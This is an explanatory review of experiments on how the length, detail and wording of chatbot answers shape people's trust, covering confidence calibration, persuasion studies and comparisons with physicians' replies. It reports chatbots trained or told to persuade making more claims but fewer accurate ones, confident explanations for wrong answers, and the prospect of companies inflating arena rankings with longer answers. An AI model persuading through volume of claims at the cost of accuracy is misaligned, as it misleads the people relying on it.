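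The journal *PNAS* prints a short summary for non-specialists with many of its papers. Markowitz had GPT-4 write new ones from the papers' abstracts, following the journal's instructions. In a sample of 800 papers, GPT-4's summaries used common words more often than the scientists' own. He chose the five pairs that differed most in their use of common words and gave 274 people one summary from each of three pairs. Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about a point and a half clearer on a seven-point scale. They also rated the supposed authors as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent.

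With 20 pairs and 250 new readers, only the result for intelligence held up clearly. The differences in credibility and trustworthiness went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Markowitz suggests that simplicity may matter more for some subjects than others, or that the effects were weaker because the new pairs differed less in their wording.

The lower ratings for intelligence fit Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes a source seem more expert. They conflict with the research on long words, perhaps because a word like "occupation" has an ordinary equivalent that every reader knows, so choosing the longer word can look like showing off. A reader who meets an unknown scientific term can't tell whether a simpler word would have done, and may assume the author needed it.

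Simpler summaries also seemed to help people understand. In the second experiment, readers answered a multiple-choice question and then described the study in their own words, and those who had read GPT-4's versions scored higher overall. The written descriptions, which Markowitz used two language models to mark, contributed most to the difference. One of the models was GPT-4, which had also written the simpler summaries, so it may have given higher marks to answers that repeated its own phrasing. The paired summaries could also differ in content, not just wording, because GPT-4 worked only from the abstracts.

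Markowitz also asked his readers whether a human or an AI had written each summary. In both experiments, they were more likely to think that a human had written GPT-4's simple summaries and that an AI had written the scientists' complicated ones.

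## Length and detail in the belief that a chatbot is right

Most of the experiments so far asked readers how satisfying an explanation was. But someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to combine needs to decide whether the answer is right. Several recent experiments measure this judgment directly. In most of them, people see hard questions with a chatbot's answers, many of which are wrong, and either estimate how likely each answer is to be correct or choose whether to accept it.

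### The same answers at three lengths

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely a chatbot's answer was to be correct from its text alone. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025. The language models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

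In the experiment on length, 179 people judged 40 answers each. The models had presented every answer in nine ways, combining three openings ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers set no limit for the long explanations and asked for as few words as possible in the short ones. Long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o, and short ones had 34, 24 and 24. The versions without an explanation, which contained only the opening and the answer, had about 9.

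Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions, so the chatbot's answers were right about as often at every explanation length. People still thought an answer more likely to be correct when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and more likely with a short one than with none. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour a difference over no difference, of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against none. Anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. A large Bayes factor can go with a small difference, so these figures are strong evidence that confidence rose with length, but they don't measure how much it rose.

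The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by pairing right answers with wrong ones, as in the invented example with padded answers, so a score of 0.5 is chance. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 with the nine-word version, which gave the answer without an explanation. The data were about four times as probable if there was no real difference as if there was one.

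Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and treated length as a sign of accuracy, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory. But the long and short explanations also differed in content. For a question about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. Its short, confident explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false, while the long one correctly cited the conservation of momentum. A third version, long and "somewhat sure", stated in five ways that the carts end up moving together. A short, unsure version ended by naming a different option as the correct answer.

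The long explanations therefore contained padding, extra reasons and sometimes better reasons, and the experiment can't show which of these raised people's confidence. None of them made people better at judging the answers.

### Two gaps between people and models

The experiment on length was the paper's second. In the first, 122 people judged answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues wanted to compare people's confidence with the model's own, which chatbots don't normally display. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

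The researchers call the first difference between people and models the *calibration gap*. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. To measure it, the researchers sorted judgements into bands by stated probability and compared each band's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. If people give the answers in a band an average probability of 90% and 60% are correct, the band's error is 0.30. The calibration error is the average of these errors across all bands, weighted by the number of judgements in each.

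The *discrimination gap* is the difference between people and models in the pairing score. A reader can do well on either calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. For example, if 55% of a chatbot's answers are correct and a reader rates every answer as 55% likely to be correct, the reader has no calibration error but hasn't distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at all.

The table gives both measures. The last column comes from a further analysis of the second experiment.

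| Measure | Model that gave the answers | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
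| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason: a model selects an answer first and then produces text that fits it, so the explanation sounds equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong.

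For the multiple-choice questions, most of people's calibration error was overconfidence. Part of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models were unsure, so that the models' confidence would range evenly from low to high. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A person whose trust matched the chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The comparison between long and short explanations doesn't have this problem, since it used the same questions at every length.

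### Wording that matched the model's confidence

The opening words also strongly affected people's confidence in an answer. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". In the experiment, these openings were unrelated to how sure the model was. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the openings reflected the model's confidence.

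They set two thresholds for each model. For GPT-3.5, the right opening was "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "I am somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "I am sure" above that. They then kept only the judgements where the person happened to have seen the opening this rule would pick. As the last column of the table shows, both gaps narrowed for all three models. For GPT-4o, people were slightly better calibrated than the model, which had been somewhat underconfident about trivia.

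These results are simulated, because nobody in the study used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both better than with ordinary explanations but by a smaller margin. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the improvement was similar.

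Matched wording helped people know which answers to doubt, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because someone who doubts an answer still needs to know a better one. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, someone who doubted an answer could look up a better one.

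### Two newer experiments with answers of different lengths

Longer explanations could also help readers by giving them more reasoning to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is a best length for catching a chatbot's mistakes. They gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. One item asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a certain assumption. Each item came with an analysis and a conclusion by GPT-5, and participants said whether the response was correct. In seven items, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning before it unchanged.

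The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into short, medium and long thirds. According to their statistical model, people spotted a wrong response 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. People judged correct responses accurately between 71% and 81% of the time at every length.

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. Each item had only one response, so the short, medium and long responses were about different items. Each length had only two or three of the seven wrong responses, so a single item with an obvious mistake could produce the whole pattern. The uncertainty intervals also overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium responses and 17% to 49% for long ones. The study's clearest result is that people often accepted wrong responses, even though the conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it.

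A wrong conclusion after sound reasoning is also an unusual mistake. A reader can catch it without knowing the subject, by noticing that the conclusion doesn't match the reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues' participants rarely had this clue, because the models' explanations usually argued for the answer given. Even if medium length helped people notice mismatches, it might not help them judge an explanation that is consistent but wrong.

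The other experiment was about persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers. Participants read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

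Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Some versions were warm, with praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments through the participant's own job or hobbies, which added about 21 words to an answer. The plain version, which did neither, was the most persuasive, and more than half of the people who talked to it lost confidence in the experts. Warmth or personalization alone reduced the persuasive effect by about 7 points on the 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

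The experiment provides no evidence that longer answers generally persuade more. Tailoring the explanations to the participant added the same number of words in a neutral tone as in a warm one, but lowered persuasion only in the neutral tone. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the added references diluted the arguments because they were unrelated to the budget.

The study wasn't designed to vary length. Both changes also made the answers easier to read, and once the researchers controlled for length and readability, neither change alone had a significant effect. They say their data can't separate the effects of these features from those of warmth and tailoring. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's position but not whether they were wrong to move.

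### Answers with and without an explanation

Chatbots rarely give an answer without supporting details. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of those details. They used facts from children's books to write questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They tried the questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right.

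In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight of these questions with the help of "Theta", an invented chatbot. Participants weren't told that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both. ChatGPT had written the explanations, each one paragraph of up to 180 words, when asked why a given answer was correct. It also wrote them for the wrong answers.

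The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and how they rated its justification from 1 to 7.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification when right | Justification when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
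| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guess wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both, from 70% to 79% for right answers and from 73% to 80% for wrong ones, averaged over answers with and without links.

Without links, people rated the justification about the same whether the answer was right or wrong, giving explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong ones 5.51. With links, they rated the justification about half a point higher when the answer was right, whether or not it came with an explanation. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and far less likely to want to ask the chatbot a follow-up question that might have uncovered a mistake. Without links, 65.3% of people had a follow-up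 question after a wrong answer with no explanation, but only 27.6% did after a wrong answer with one.

People did not take significantly longer when the answer came with an explanation. When the answer was right and had no links, they spent 1.08 minutes on a question with the explanation and 1.05 minutes without it. They may have skimmed the explanation, or people given a bare answer may have spent the time thinking about the question.

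Since answers either had an explanation or did not, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of detail. Padding might have been as convincing as facts. But the results about contradictions suggest that the facts mattered to some readers. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the populations given, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

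So specific details can expose a mistake as well as make an answer look well supported. But about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that the text beneath it refuted. The figure comes from only three questions, which may have been easier than the others.

Links had a different effect from explanations. They raised agreement with right answers by 6 points when there was no explanation, and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, and those who did were right more often. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they hadn't. People who click may also be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were mostly accurate, and links to inaccurate pages would presumably help less.

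### The model's own working and arguments on both sides

In a study using engineering entrance problems, Palod and colleagues found that an explanation arguing only for the model's answer made participants more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They also tested showing the steps the model produced on the way to its answer, and giving the case against the answer as well as the case for it. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

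The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long sequence of steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. One group saw the full trace, and another saw a summary of it, which is roughly what the largest AI companies show their users. A third group saw an explanation, written afterward, with arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
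|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues say that traces, like one-sided explanations, increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost the same share of wrong ones. People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers.

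The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that reduced "false trust", its term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its own table, all four kinds of explanation reduced this share, and the two-sided one reduced it most.

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 57.3% of all the answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. This counts against the idea that any additional text makes an answer more believable. The two-sided explanation presumably didn't raise acceptance because some of its text argued against the answer. The result resembles the one with links, where readers gained some independent reason to reject an answer.

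With 25 people in each group, each percentage for right or wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, a difference of about seven judgements, which could easily be chance. Two-sided explanations and full traces also led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, so we can't tell from this study which is better. The results only justify testing two-sided explanations on a larger group.

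How helpful people found a trace was a poor guide to whether they should trust the answer. When they found the full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so in those cases an unhelpful trace was a useful warning.

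The explanations differed in content as well as length, but the full trace and its summary came from the same reasoning. People accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones with the full trace, compared with 66.0% and 51.0% with the summary. Both differences are in the direction of the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, but differences this small between groups of 25 add little evidence for it.

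### Factual claims in political conversations

The experiments described so far tested people's belief in an answer to a factual question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied chatbots that tried to change people's opinions. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation.

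The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most successful was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. With that instruction, the chatbot moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 when its only instruction was to be as persuasive as it could.

The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test, mostly with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with other strategies. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim went with a further shift of 0.30 points.

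Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so they can't be sure that the claims caused the shift. Telling a chatbot to use facts may also change its tone or the quality of its arguments, and messages with more claims are usually longer. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion averaged 0.76, but with only eight strategies to compare, the interval around it runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

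Another of their results suggests that the number of claims explains only part of a chatbot's persuasiveness. For some open-source models, they had the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a reward model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made the chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about a third of a point, so most of the gain probably came from something else in the chosen replies.

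The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Added detail therefore raises the risk of error more than the example with five claims suggests. Even if each claim had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, a conversation with 25 claims would have only a 7% chance of containing no false ones, and that chance shrinks further as accuracy falls.

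Listeners don't seem to adjust for this. Yazan and colleagues cite the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and another on persuading voters, as evidence that inaccurate claims can persuade people as well as accurate ones. One would expect this if people respond to the number of claims and can't check them during the conversation.

Claims seem to work the same way for human speakers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders and found that the people who made more checkable claims were more persuasive. The analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The paper concludes that the number of claims may explain much of the chatbots' advantage, since a chatbot can supply far more information in the same conversation.

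An opinion on a political issue is different from a belief that an answer is correct, since a person can move 10 points towards a policy without believing every statistic that supports it. Kim and colleagues showed that one paragraph of supporting detail makes people more willing to accept an answer. The political experiments still extend this finding, because they suggest that more detail can persuade people further, even when a smaller share of it is true.

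### Technical vocabulary in chatbot answers

None of these experiments varied only the technical vocabulary of a chatbot's answers. The study by Yazan and colleagues came closest, with tailored explanations that used terms from the participant's own field. But those terms were familiar to the participant, unlike jargon, and the explanations also included analogies and extra words.

Technical terms may still have contributed to the results on length. In the question about the carts, GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation mentioned an "inelastic collision" and the "law of conservation of momentum", while the nine-word version contained no such terms. If people trusted the longer text more, the physics vocabulary may be part of the reason.

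Experiments on human-written explanations support conflicting predictions about whether jargon makes people more likely to believe a chatbot's answer. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made complete explanations little or no more satisfying. Chatbots usually give fairly complete explanations, which suggests that jargon would add little to a typical chatbot answer. But they also found that jargon made the source of a complete explanation seem more expert, and people might believe an answer from an apparent expert even if they don't enjoy reading it. A direct test would replace terms such as "inelastic collision" in a chatbot's answer with plain words such as "a crash in which the carts stick together", keep the claims and length the same, and ask people how likely the answer is to be right.

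## Lay ratings of chatbot answers and of answers by people

People often rate a chatbot's answer higher than one that a person wrote. The chatbot's answer is usually several times as long, so its length and detail may explain the higher rating. But most studies that make this comparison use the answers as written, which also differ in tone, structure and accuracy, so they can't isolate the effect of length as well as experiments that vary only length. Their results suggest that length accounts for part of the chatbots' advantage, but not all of it.

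### Volunteer doctors on Reddit

Much of this research goes back to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), a study from the first weeks of ChatGPT. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer medical questions, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each physician's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

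The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. They rated the quality of its information 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for the physicians' replies. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52.

The raters in the study by Ayers and colleagues were not lay people. They were co-authors of the paper and did not rate accuracy separately. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have mistaken length for empathy.

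The chatbot's advantage shrank when the physician had written more. Raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 71.4% of comparisons with physician replies of above-median length, and in 62.0% of comparisons with the longest quarter of physician replies. Its lead over an even split fell from 28.6 points overall to 12.0 against the longest quarter. This doesn't show that length caused more than half of the lead, because physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care. But the longest quarter began at about 62 words, so many of these replies were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's.

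Some of the chatbot's extra words were useful. When a patient had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician advised flushing it and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot's reply included instructions to rinse it for at least 15 minutes and a list of symptoms that needed urgent care. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply.

In another case, a patient had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician listed eight warning signs that should send the patient to an emergency room. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, even though they scored the physician's information higher (4.67 against 4.33). The chatbot's reply was longer, and they rated it twice as empathetic.

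Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with 1,454 American adults, using 65 of the same questions. Each person read one question and one reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 5 as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly varied who had written the reply and, separately, who they said had written it.

| Stated author | Actual author | Quality of information | Trust |
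|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.10 | 2.76 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Physician | Physician | 3.22 | 3.12 |

Lay readers rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 0.84 to 0.97 points higher than the physicians', depending on the stated author. Among health professionals, the gap was 0.87 points. Each lay reader saw only one reply, so they rated the physicians' short replies lower even without a longer one for comparison.

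The effect of telling people who wrote a reply is less certain. Ruben and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, including one that tested whether they remembered the stated author. Of those who remained, 978 had read that the author was a physician and only 476 that it was a chatbot. If people in the chatbot group failed the checks more often, the remaining groups may have differed in other ways too.

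Research assistants scored the replies on 13 features, using a three-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The largest difference was in how hurried a reply seemed, which averaged 2.42 for physicians and 1.11 for the chatbot. The chatbot's replies also had more structure and more biomedical information. Both sets averaged 1.28 for medical jargon, so technical vocabulary is unlikely to explain the higher ratings.

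Very short replies are more likely to seem hurried, so this difference may largely reflect length. Ruben and colleagues tested which groups of features predicted empathy ratings but did not include word count, so their results can't separate the effects of length and warmth.

Physicians' answers on Reddit may also be shorter than those they write elsewhere. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, collected 100 answers from a website where patients pay to ask physicians questions. These averaged 194 words, almost four times the Reddit average and close to ChatGPT's in the original study. But chatbots' answers had also grown longer by May 2025, when GPT-4o averaged 477 words on the same questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889. Burns and colleagues did not collect quality ratings.

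### Replies to patient messages

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 lay volunteers from a research registry rated replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to their own clinicians. The messages came from electronic health records at Stanford. Three volunteers rated each reply from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied).

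Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for the AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians' replies. The AI replies were nearly six times as long, averaging 1,471 characters to the clinicians' 254. The comparison slightly favored the AI, because the researchers had generated several sets of AI replies and used the set that clinicians rated best.

Kim, Chen and colleagues also tested whether longer replies got higher ratings. Among the clinicians' replies, satisfaction was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of length. Among the AI replies, it was 0.10 higher, which is not distinguishable from zero. They suggest that extreme brevity may lower patients' satisfaction.

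These results may mean that adding length helps only up to a point. A reply of only "Yes, keep taking it" leaves the patient wondering why and for how long. A second sentence can answer those questions, but by the tenth the patient may have none left.

The data are compatible with a ceiling but don't establish one. The researchers did not test whether 0.23 and 0.10 differ, and a rough calculation from the published P values suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The longer clinician replies may also have been better for other reasons, such as the clinician having more time.

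The results for separate specialties don't fit the idea of a ceiling well either. Clinicians' replies in internal medicine were the shortest, at 146 characters on average, so a ceiling would imply that extra words helped most there. Yet the length of these replies had almost no association with satisfaction (0.006). In endocrinology, the association was nearly as strong for the AI replies (0.25) as for the clinicians' (0.31), though neither was statistically significant. Each specialty had fewer than 90 ratings for each kind of reply, so these figures are uncertain.

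Even a real ceiling wouldn't show how much of the 0.91-point gap comes from length, because few, if any, of the AI replies can have been as short as a typical clinician's. To measure the effect of length, someone would have to ask the chatbot for 250-character replies and have patients rate those as well.

### Answers about weight-loss surgery

In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked patients whether answers were too long or too short. They collected 200 questions about bariatric surgery, which treats severe obesity, and had two specialists and GPT-4o answer each one in German. 189 bariatric patients each received ten questions with both answers, without knowing who had written which.

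On a scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal, patients rated the physicians' answers too short (2.4 on average) and the chatbot's slightly too long (3.4). They rated the chatbot's answers much more complete (4.5 against 3.4), and 64.9% preferred them, while 18.5% preferred the physicians'.

The chatbot's answers were 0.4 points above the ideal length, while the physicians' were 0.6 points below it. The table shows the results by how difficult the specialists considered each question.

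| Difficulty | Characters, physicians | Characters, chatbot | Completeness, physicians | Completeness, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (97 questions) | 162 | 489 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Medium (90) | 282 | 674 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Hard (13) | 345 | 659 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The physicians' answers to medium questions were 120 characters longer than their answers to easy ones, and patients rated them 0.2 points more complete. Over the 200 questions, the chatbot's answers averaged about 356 characters longer than the physicians', which at that rate would account for about 0.6 of the 1.1-point gap in completeness. This estimate is rough because medium and easy questions differ in more than the length of their answers.

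Another bariatric expert, who also didn't know the source of each answer, found the two sets of answers similar in accuracy and completeness. He thought that 13 of the chatbot's answers and 9 of the physicians' needed correcting, and that one of the chatbot's was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Patients, however, saw a large gap in completeness. Inflated ratings may explain part of that gap, but patients may also need background that an expert takes for granted.

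Longer answers did not always contain more relevant information. One patient asked whether it was safe to take the antibiotic cefuroxime for an ear infection after gastric bypass surgery. The physician explained that the surgery can reduce drug absorption, but that cefuroxime should still work well enough. The chatbot's longer answer was that cefuroxime is usually fine, and that the patient should follow the instructions and watch for side effects. It did not mention absorption, the main reason to ask the question after this surgery.

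It is unclear whether education affects these ratings. According to the paper's abstract, less educated patients preferred the chatbot's answers more strongly. But in the results, less educated patients rated the physicians' answers higher for completeness, and more educated patients rated the chatbot's higher.

### Ratings that allow for length

Comparing replies of similar length, or adjusting for word count, is a more direct way to estimate the role of length. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) adjusted for word count in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*. They gave the same 12 diabetes cases to six senior clinicians and a system based on GPT-5.1, and the clinicians later rated each other's replies and the system's. These raters were specialists, so the results may not hold for lay people.

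The system's replies averaged 4.37 out of 5 for overall quality, and the clinicians' replies averaged 3.58. The system wrote 211 words on average and the clinicians 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words. Word count did not significantly predict the overall rating. Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones were rated slightly less empathetic.

One of the six clinicians wrote 191 words on average, nearly as many as the system. The system was rated higher than every clinician, including this one, which suggests it had some advantage besides length, though this evidence comes from one person's writing. When raters guessed which replies were the system's, they were right 87.5% of the time, so their opinions of AI may also have affected their ratings.

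In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT although its answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against the physicians' 77. The evaluators, who ranged from beginner to expert, recognised almost every chatbot answer.

Researchers can also remove most of the difference in length in advance. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply to each patient's question. They were studying whether patients can tell ChatGPT's replies from human ones. If patients instead rated the quality of each reply, the same design would show how much of the chatbots' advantage remains at similar length.

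### Errors that raters missed

A higher rating for a chatbot's answer is more worrying if the answer is wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied this by giving ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found that 52% of its answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than the human answers.

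Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers. Overall, they preferred the human answers and rated them higher for correctness and quality, but they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. The human answers were usually shorter, so readers who know something about a subject can favour shorter answers, though they still miss many errors.

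The programmers cited comprehensiveness and good writing as reasons for preferring incorrect answers. These reasons are self-reported, and the study didn't measure the effect of length. ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and less negative than the human ones, and the study didn't vary any of these features separately.

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". In the main experiment, 96 lay readers each rated ten answers drawn from three groups, without knowing who had written them.

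| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Average number of words | 47 | 44 | 40 |

Lay readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers as valid, only eight percentage points below the rate for high-accuracy ones. Length can't explain this, because the low-accuracy answers were, if anything, the shortest. For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, in which air is trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered in one sentence that the surgery might help. The doctor explained at greater length that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain.

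The AI answers may have benefited from clearer writing. Readers rated how well they understood each answer, and the averages out of 5 were 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers, 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and unfinished sentences. Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly between the groups, but such formulas don't detect those errors.

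An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four physicians chose "maybe" or worse. This group could include an answer that received a "yes" and three "maybes", which no physician had called wrong, so the 87% figure is not the share of errors that readers missed. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a later comparison, physicians rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers only when they knew the source. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been more accurate than they were rated.

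## Length in blind votes between chatbots

Websites called *arenas* continuously collect the public's judgements of chatbot answers. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. This is a *blind preference vote* because the site reveals the models' names only afterwards. The best-known site, Chatbot Arena, began as a project of the research group LMSYS and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena.

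Arenas turn these votes into rankings, and AI companies advertise their models' positions. If voters favour long answers, a company can climb the ranking by making its model write more.

### From votes to a ranking

A chatbot's share of wins is a poor measure of its quality because some chatbots face stronger opponents than others. Arenas therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two chatbots' scores.

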